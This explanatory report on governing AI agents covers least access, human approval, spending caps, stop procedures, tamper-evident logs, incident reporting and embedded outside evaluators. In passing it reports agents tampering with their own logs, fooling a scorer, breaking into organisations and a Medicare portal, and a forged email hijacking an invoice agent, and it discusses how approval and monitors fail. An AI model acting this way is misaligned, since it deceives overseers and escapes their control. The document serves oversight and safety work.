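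Researchers, AI companies and officials who met in Singapore that May compiled a similar list of practices from around the world. They agreed most clearly on giving agents as little access as possible, but called their findings exploratory and acknowledged large gaps. For instance, practices for groups of interacting agents are still immature, and no single company can stop an error that spreads between agents run by several companies.

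### Define the task and grant the least access

The firm starts by writing down the task, including the parts a colleague would take for granted: match this month's invoices with orders and deliveries, correct the matching records, pay the invoices that agree, and leave the orders unchanged. It can then work out the least access the agent needs. The agent has to read orders and suppliers' emails about invoices, but it doesn't need to change orders or see personnel files.

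Software should enforce these limits wherever possible. An instruction not to edit orders works only if the agent follows it, whereas an accounting system can reject the edit. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system. It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule is not enough for the clerk whose login can change suppliers' bank details, because an agent using that login could change them too, even though its task doesn't require it. The agent should have its own login, with narrower access, that expires when the task ends.

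Restricting an agent's access can make it less useful. The updated framework, which IMDA published in May after feedback from over 60 companies, describes Stability Solutions, a firm with 26 agents working around the clock. The firm gives its internal agents as much information as possible so they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. An agent that could see only the engineers' files would miss the clash. The firm put much tighter limits on its first agent for outsiders, which works from a selected set of data. This distinction seems sensible as a defence against outside attacks, but it offers less protection against an internal agent that oversteps on its own.

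### Sort actions by whether anyone can undo them

The firm next lists what the agent can do and asks how hard each action would be to reverse. The firm can reschedule a meeting but can't unsend an email to a supplier. Other actions become harder to reverse over time. A wrong entry in the accounts is easy to correct today but much harder once the firm has used it in a tax return.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. IMDA reports the result:

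| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old system, but the case study gives no error rates. The top row also looks optimistic, because password resets and access requests are fully reversible only if nobody uses the access before the mistake is found. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person will still know what they read.

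### Two hundred actions a day

Suppose the invoice agent handles about 20 invoices a day and takes ten actions on each. A clerk who takes ten seconds to approve each of these 200 actions spends about 33 minutes a day on approvals. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the clerk can read only 40 words in ten seconds, so they can't read a supplier's email, let alone compare it with the order. Most of the requests are for harmless searches, so the clerk soon gets used to clicking "approve".

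Suppose only ten of the 200 actions are irreversible: four batches of payments, five emails to suppliers and one change to a supplier's bank details. A clerk who reviews only these, for two minutes each, spends 20 minutes a day. That is 13 minutes less than reviewing all 200, and each irreversible action gets 12 times as much attention.

Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 100 irreversible actions is wrong, and that the clerk catches 30% of the mistakes by spending ten seconds on each action and 90% by spending two minutes. Over 21 working days, the agent would take 210 irreversible actions and get about two wrong.

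| What the clerk reviews | Time per day | Irreversible mistakes that get through each month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 actions, ten seconds each | 33 minutes | 1.5 |
| The ten irreversible actions, two minutes each | 20 minutes | 0.2 |
| Only nine of them, because the firm sorted one as reversible | 18 minutes | 0.4 |
| The ten, plus 60 reversible actions sorted as irreversible | 140 minutes | 0.2 |

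Sorting actions correctly matters as much as reviewing them. In the third row, one wrongly sorted action a day roughly doubles the number of mistakes that get through.

The change of bank details is the easiest action to misclassify, because it looks like an ordinary edit that anyone can reverse. Suppose the agent accepts a forged email and changes the account number. The clerk approves each batch of payments because it shows the right supplier and amount. By the time the supplier complains a month later, eight payments of £450, £3,600 in all, have gone to a stranger. The firm should therefore classify an action by what could happen before anyone notices a mistake, rather than by whether it can be reversed in the database.

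Requiring approval for too many actions can also make reviews hasty. The last row calls for 140 minutes of review, but a clerk with only 20 minutes to spare can give each of the 70 actions about 17 seconds, which is close to the ten-second glance that the firm wanted to get rid of.

A firm can also avoid the need for approval by not letting an agent take irreversible actions. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos about where clients' wealth came from, but the agents can't approve a client or make any other decision. This is safer than letting them decide, though the bank still depends on people reading the drafts critically.

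### How people actually supervise agents

Some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which in early 2026 published a study of use of its models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the main findings, and Blockchain News gives these figures:

| | New users | Users with 750 sessions |
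| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users approve less in advance and step in more often while the agent works. This looks more like a change in how they supervise than a loss of interest. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just change the setting once they know the product.

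The study also does not show that the interruptions caught anything dangerous, since a programmer may interrupt because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the request. Even a watchful user can only interrupt an action that takes long enough to notice. Watching is therefore a poor safeguard for payments, which are over in a second, though it suits file edits, which the user can undo afterwards.

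The evidence on people who approve each action is more worrying. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's data, that users approved 97% of requests to run a single command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%. Neither figure measures whether people read the requests. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who checked every request perfectly would approve 97% of them, and so might a user who rejected 3% at random.

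IMDA's updated framework recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Response time is more informative, because nobody can check a 400-word request in four seconds. A better test would be to plant requests the clerk should refuse, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans their staff check. If the clerk approved 12 of 20 planted requests, the firm would know that its approval process caught fewer than half of such mistakes. The firm would need to make sure that approving a planted request had no effect.

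IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, making the risk clear, and asking for a written reason when the stakes are high. For the change of bank details, the clerk should see the old and new account numbers and the email that prompted the change, then ring the supplier on a number already on file. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score, but this advice is weaker because agents are still poor at judging when they have failed, and a high score could lead the clerk to skip the phone call.

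Several AI companies accept that requiring human approval for every action doesn't work. In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a serious weakness, and Microsoft argued for seeking human approval only in high-impact or uncertain cases. The companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but they are right about the arithmetic as long as someone sorts the actions well.

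### Cap spending and duration

Some mistakes will get through approval, so the firm also needs a limit on their total cost. A daily limit is more useful than a limit on each payment, because the agent makes hundreds of payments a month. The most the firm can lose is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. If the limit is £10,000 and somebody checks the bank account every second day, the firm can lose at most about £20,000.

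Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses this approach for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorises a maximum total transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware checks each action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The cap works even if nobody understands why the agent tried to exceed it. It doesn't prevent wrong payments that keep the total below the maximum, and a large margin makes it less useful.

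Time limits matter because an agent that runs longer can do more before anyone checks it. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's data, the median turn took 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A one-hour limit would have interrupted very few people's work. When the limit expires, or when no approver is available, the agent should wait. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default if the approval system fails. This is safe for most payments but would be a bad rule for an agent that controls a cooling system.

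### Name who can stop the agent, and rehearse

Somebody has to be able to stop the agent at any hour without first asking a manager. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping is an institutional practice rather than a switch. He begins with the simplest case, the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Pressing it required no permission or expertise. An agent's supervisor may first have to work out from a screen of routine entries that something is wrong.

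Whoever has the power to stop an agent also needs to know when there is a problem. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack of July 2026 without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. OpenAI had the most control over the agents but did not know during the attack that they were responsible.

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If the agent has marked an invoice as paid but has not yet sent the money, stopping it leaves a false record and an unpaid supplier. Perez compares such cases to chemical plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in a safe order. Agents pose a further difficulty because one part of a system may keep running after another has stopped, for example if the agent has already handed work to a second agent.

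The invoice firm can find these problems by rehearsing. On an ordinary day, the named person stops the agent halfway through a batch without warning the team. Staff record how long the agent keeps acting, which jobs are half finished, and whether any other program is still following the agent's instructions. They then pay that day's suppliers by hand. The rehearsal would disrupt a morning's work, but it might show that finding someone who knows the procedure takes 25 minutes, long enough for the agent to take all of its 200 actions.

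Firms also need to be ready for a stop that somebody else orders. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the misuse the government had cited. For those 19 days, a firm whose invoice agent ran on Fable 5 would have needed another model or clerks who still knew how to process invoices.

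### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding duties about stopping an AI system in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or something similar for systems it classes as high-risk, but does not specify who should press it, on what evidence, or who is responsible if nobody does. None of the 40 instruments fully covers how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may start again.

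Perez also had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was usually the authority to do so in cases of false information or economic harm, and the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a collection of harmful incidents may leave out systems that someone stopped before they did harm. The difference between kinds of harm is more useful, because it suggests that giving a regulator the power to halt agents will achieve little unless the companies that run them have built a way to halt them.

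Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would allow emergency orders to the companies that provide the underlying infrastructure, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence needed for a stop. He also proposes fallbacks that don't depend on AI, for cases where a stop fails.

The emergency power is the most contentious part. In June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic objected that nobody had shown any harm. An authority that can halt an agent within hours could do so for bad reasons, so the power needs a standard of evidence and a quick way to challenge its use. Perez's case for better law is persuasive here too, since the government intervened without any law designed for the purpose.

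### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued for a firmer limit more than a year before agents attacked their company. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over control. It calls a system fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code without limits set by people. Each step towards full autonomy gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake and lets a mistake do harm in more ways. Mitchell and her colleagues prefer agents that leave people some control, which they think would keep many of the benefits at less risk.

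One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. A system that could launch a response on its own might have done so before anyone checked.

The obvious objection is that human control is often a formality. A clerk who clicks through 200 requests a day, barely reading them, has no real control over the agent. This may even be worse than having no clerk, because managers who believe somebody is checking relax their other precautions. The approval rates of 93% and 97% make the objection serious but don't prove it.

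But the reply is an argument against bad approval, not for full autonomy. The people who checked the missile warning had a second source of information and a strong reason to doubt the first. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary has no second source, but could get one by phoning the supplier. If a firm can't give its reviewers the time and information they need to refuse, it should take the power away from the agent rather than keep requiring a meaningless signature.

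Mitchell and her colleagues' argument is also compatible with agents that work alone under strict limits. An agent that can make only reversible edits, up to a cap, may need no approvals all day. It would have a lot of autonomy but could do only modest harm. The case against autonomy is strongest when agents have wide scope and work unsupervised for long periods, as Aguirre also argues. That case would be weaker if, over a long period, agents with wide powers caused no more serious harm than supervised agents doing the same work.

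### When the agent is more capable than its supervisor

Restricting what an agent may do is a worthwhile protection against present harms, even if approval works badly. Narrow access, reversible actions and spending caps limit the loss when the clerk approving the agent's actions isn't paying attention, and they let the firm estimate in advance roughly how much it could lose.

The main benefit for preventing loss of control is that organisations get practice in correcting AI systems. An organisation that has rehearsed stopping its agents knows who makes the decision, what will stop working, and how to continue without them. If a government needed AI companies to withdraw a dangerous model, companies that had withdrawn a model before would be much better placed to comply, and so would their customers.

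These limits may not work on a system more capable than the people who set them. Approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer understands the action. A clerk can understand a change of bank details, but an engineer at an AI developer may have two minutes to judge a change to training code that would have taken a person two days to write. Sorting actions also requires people to foresee the consequences. For example, the developer can restore the old code, but by then a model trained with the new code may have helped to build its successor.

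Caps on money, computing time and network access depend less than approval does on understanding each action, so they should remain useful for longer. Their effectiveness is still limited by how well their designers anticipated what could go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares would see the same weakness in a well-sealed test environment.

Developers can at least find out when approval starts to fail. They could plant faults in each new model's work and measure how many their reviewers find in the time they normally have. If reviewers found 80% of the faults in one model's work and 40% in its successor's, requiring more approvals would not help much. The developer would do better to narrow the new model's access until reviewers, perhaps with better tools, could follow its work again.

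## Letting others check: records, incident reports and outside evaluators

A developer can plant faults in its agents' work to find out whether its reviewers still catch them. Its customers and regulators learn the result only if the developer tells them or lets outsiders check. Action logs, incident reports and outside evaluators all make outside checks possible, but each can become a formality.

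### Why a developer's word is weak evidence

Nearly every developer will say its agent is safe, so customers learn little from the claim. Suppose 100 developers have a safe agent, 100 have an unsafe one, and all 200 call their agents safe. A customer who picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting a safe agent, the same as before the developers made their claims. An outside evaluator improves those odds only by finding faults in the unsafe agents and reporting them. The rates in the table are invented.

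| Source of the assurance | Safe agents with a clean report | Unsafe agents with a clean report | Chance that an agent with a clean report is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer alone | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| An evaluator with little access, who finds 10 of the 100 faults | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| An evaluator with good access, who finds 60 but reports only 30 | 100 | 70 | 59% |
| An evaluator with good access, who finds and reports 60 | 100 | 40 | 71% |

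An outside evaluator's access determines how many faults it finds. Its independence affects how many it reports, since an evaluator that needs the developer's next contract has a reason to leave out doubtful cases. The evaluator also needs the freedom to publish, because if developers can block bad reports, outsiders can't distinguish a developer whose faults were found from one that never invited an evaluator. Published faults must also have consequences, because a developer has little reason to fix them if customers keep buying and regulators can't act.

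Outside evaluators can also catch an honest developer's mistakes by reading its arguments closely. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully.

A company's admission of a failure is better evidence than its assurance of safety, because it has little to gain from inventing a failure. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations, readers had good reason to believe it, but less reason to believe that nothing else had happened.

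### What a log must contain

The forged email led the invoice agent to send a supplier's payments to a stranger, but the firm's accounting system shows only that a certain login changed an account number on 3 March. To find out why, an investigator needs a log of what the agent received and did.

| The investigator's question | What the log has to contain |
| --- | --- |
| Which agent made the change? | An identifier for that particular run, with the versions of the model and its instructions |
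| Who had set the task? | The person or firm behind it, and the permission the agent used |
| What led to the change? | The forged email, exactly as it reached the agent |
| What did the agent do next? | Every action in order, with its time and result |
| Did other agents take part? | The messages that passed between them |
| Who approved it? | The clerk's name and what the clerk saw on the screen |

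*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose agents deal with other firms' agents, has a similar list. It treats logging the whole chain of actions as a foundation for other controls, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this logging.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any security-critical system. The Hugging Face agents had already tampered with records of their own actions. A common technique makes later tampering detectable. The logging program computes a short fingerprint of each entry and includes the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation, so a change to entry 40 alters every fingerprint from there on. If the firm sends each day's final fingerprint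 to its auditor, neither the agent nor a manager can rewrite that day's log unnoticed. The technique can't detect entries that were false when written or events that the program never logged.

People can also destroy a log by accident, as OpenAI did when it replaced the affected system after the 4 July outage. A firm should copy its records before it repairs anything.

Someone then has to read the records. The invoice agent takes 200 actions a day, which produces about 4,200 entries in a working month, and a clerk can easily check the few dozen around one bad payment. The Hugging Face agents, however, exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Reading each message once, at 20 seconds per message, would take one person about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. The investigators used an AI model for some of the sorting.

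Logs are already very useful to customers and regulators because they can be used to settle who pays for a loss. For people worried about superintelligence, logs also preserve early evidence of agents seeking access or deceiving people. That evidence is useful only if people can understand what the agents were doing. If people come to need AI to interpret the logs of more capable AI, they will also need a reason to trust the AI that interprets them.

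### From an agent to somebody who answers for it

A log entry that reads "invoice agent" is little help if the firm runs 30 copies of that agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare it to the identity of a particular Boeing 747, which an inspector can also use to find information about other aircraft of the same type. A supplier who received an odd request from an agent could use the agent's identifier to look up which system had sent it. Chan and his colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting real people.

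Agents that create other agents make tracing harder. An agent could split a harmful job into pieces and give each piece to a sub-agent, whose work would look innocent on its own. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that identifiers should link every sub-agent to the agent that created it. OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account on another, can't do this or connect what one agent does at different companies.

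Records have to identify a person or an organisation that is responsible. After the forged email, the model's developer could blame the firm that set up the agent, the firm could blame the clerk who approved the change, and the clerk could blame a confusing screen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning responsibility in advance to a role or a system's owner, so that nobody has to find a single decisive culprit afterwards. If the firm's contracts make its head of finance answerable for payments, the supplier at least knows whom to contact.

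Criminals can steal identifiers, or use them to target particular agents and their users. An agent that has escaped its developer's control would presumably leave its identifier off. The missing identifier would expose it on services that deal only with identified agents, but services that people and ordinary programs also use can't turn away every visitor without one. Identifiers therefore help much more with fraud and accidents than with an agent that is trying to hide.

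They also create a new concentration of information. A company that could trace every agent's dealings would know a lot about its customers' businesses. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another paper led by Chan, compares identifiers with activity logs and real-time monitoring, and discusses what each means for privacy and the concentration of power.

### What developers publish about their agents

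Logs are mostly private, so a firm choosing an agent has to rely on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, surveys this information for 30 widely used and highly agentic products. It covers six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, so a buyer could compare such results for at most five agents. The other developers may have run tests without publishing the results. Some may have tested the underlying model and assumed that the result carried over to the agent. That assumption is risky because an agent can do things that a model that only writes text can't, such as overwrite an order or email a supplier. The Index describes products as they were in 2025, and some developers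 may have published more since.

A disclosure rate is useful to a regulator, who can ask the 25 what they are hiding or haven't done. But if the Index became an influential ranking, developers could improve their position by publishing any safety result, however easy the test. The Index also leaves out models that developers use only internally, which most worry people who fear loss of control.

### The Medicare portal case

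Incident reports are meant to reach people whom the developer's ordinary publications don't. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. Discovery came in August, and the government received notice on 10 September. The months alone fix the delays only within limits:

| Interval | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
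| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
| Discovery to notice | 10 days | 40 days |
| Access to notice | 72 days | 101 days |

The government therefore could not look for damage, close the route the agent had used, or warn anyone affected for at least ten weeks. Such delays matter for present harms because a thief can use someone's details within hours of obtaining them, and for loss of control because the same agent, or other copies of it, may keep using the same method elsewhere.

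Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so they would have affected only the second interval. Shortening the first interval would require better logs and people to read them. A strict deadline may discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to report. Regulators should therefore be wary of treating a large number of reports as a sign of a dangerous company. A developer that searches 141,006 runs and reports six incidents may be safer than one that reports none because it has never searched.

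### Who has to report, and how fast

California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and the European Union regulates them through its AI Act. These laws set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Place | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
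| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| European Union | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

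Notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if the developer discovered the incident on or after 26 August. For any discovery date in August, it would have missed a 72-hour limit, unless the developer had taken days to decide that an incident had occurred. It would also have missed the five-day limit that the EU's code sets for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

But the definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and it doesn't obviously cover an agent that enters a government portal and hurts nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to fool their scorer might qualify, although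 lawyers could dispute whether they showed a "materially" greater risk.

Requiring reports only when someone is injured is a poor design for anyone worried about superintelligence, because they also want to hear about near misses. Aviation has a better model. Pilots in the United States can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and they get some protection from penalties in return. An equivalent for AI would collect cases in which an agent exceeded its authorised scope and somebody stopped it in time. Companies might still withhold embarrassing cases, but they could no longer use the lack of injuries as an excuse for not reporting.

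An Illinois employment law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. This notice goes to the people affected rather than to an emergency office, and it helps a rejected applicant ask questions or bring a discrimination claim. It has no bearing on loss of control, and it can be reduced to a line at the bottom of a form.

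Audit duties are weaker than reporting duties. California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Perez points out that US state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but confer no power to halt a system. A regulator could therefore receive a prompt and accurate report and still have to rely on the developer to act voluntarily.

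### METR inside Anthropic

Without a general audit duty, most detailed outside checking happens by agreement. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

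Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic sets these categories in advance and encourages its staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague. Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see what the six see.

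METR wrote its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research under an earlier arrangement, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. KSL reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

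Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster.

His second reason is a serious one. If METR's report had explained how to double the speed of AI research, it could have caused the acceleration it was warning about. But this argument gets stronger as the findings get more alarming, so the public will see less of the findings it has most reason to examine. METR's own record is consistent with this. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and judged its redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers,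 stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Most of the key evidence was missing from the November report. The three reports had different subjects, so this may not be a trend.

Developers could keep the recipe secret and still have it checked if they showed the redacted evidence to a government body or another evaluator under the same duty of confidence. If that reviewer agreed with METR, the public could rely on two independent judgements instead of one. Such access can reveal shortcomings in a public report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the report on acceleration, drew on both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

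### Who pays the evaluators, and how many there are

METR accepts no payment from the developers it assesses. Donors fund it, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. But it still depends on those developers for access to their models, which they let it use for free, and a developer that disliked a report could decline to invite METR back.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, as listed by Clubic, include having no financial or operational dependence on the company. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant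 business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture's specialists may still do careful work, and a large consultancy can supply staff that a small non-profit can't. But a finding that hurt Anthropic's sales would also hurt a business in which Accenture has a share.

Staff numbers limit how much outside evaluators can check. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He would still rather have the six than nobody. That seems right, provided that readers treat their reports as covering only what they had time to examine.

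Small teams can find a lot when the question is narrow. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Fixing such weaknesses immediately benefits both companies that rely on the monitors and people who fear a rogue deployment.

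Giving outside evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to several developers would be an attractive target for a state that wanted those developers' secrets. This gives Anthropic a better reason to withhold its architecture than commercial caution alone.

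### What became of the September pledges

Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, the companies had made different amounts of progress. Anthropic has given METR roughly the access it promised, with the exceptions described above, but its other evaluators have much less. It plans three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish.

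OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
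| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data where their work requires it. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in an interview, for example that a safeguard was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but readers might never learn what the employee said.

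thezvi welcomes the projects and concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is arguably an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI replies that standards for such work don't exist yet, and it describes this as a first phase. The terms of the follow-on studies planned for 2027 will show whether it meant that. Wider scope and longer stays would support OpenAI's account, and another round of narrow projects would support thezvi's.

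Staff also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could have access to the company's offices, systems and staff and still learn very little from interviews.

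### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the external evaluator.

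Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not create a common or government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves, so each can choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Anthropic can point to METR.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. Financial auditors work to common accounting standards, and a regulator can punish them for signing off false accounts. An AI auditor under the accord has to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company that intended its controls to do very little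 could pass.

The science of evaluation is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to groups of agents. Auditors can more easily establish whether a company kept its logs, investigated its incidents and restricted its agents' access, and those facts already matter to customers. Establishing whether an unreleased model would try to escape human control is much harder, and a certificate that covered both might lead people to trust that finding more than the evidence justifies.

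Customers can impose some of the consequences that the accord lacks. The online retailer could require its supplier to hand over each evaluator's report, including the list of what the evaluator wasn't allowed to see, and could keep the right to cancel the contract without penalty if the supplier ended the evaluator's access. A developer that sold agents to thousands of such firms would hesitate to end its evaluators' access. But when a developer keeps a model for its own research, there are no customers to lose, so any pressure to act on a bad report has to come from the state or from promises the developer has already made.

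## Conditions set in advance for continuing, pausing or releasing

A threshold commitment is a promise to add safeguards, or to stop, once a system reaches a stated capability. Companies have reason to make this promise early, because people judge a risk more leniently once they have paid to develop a model and announced its launch.

### How a threshold commitment works

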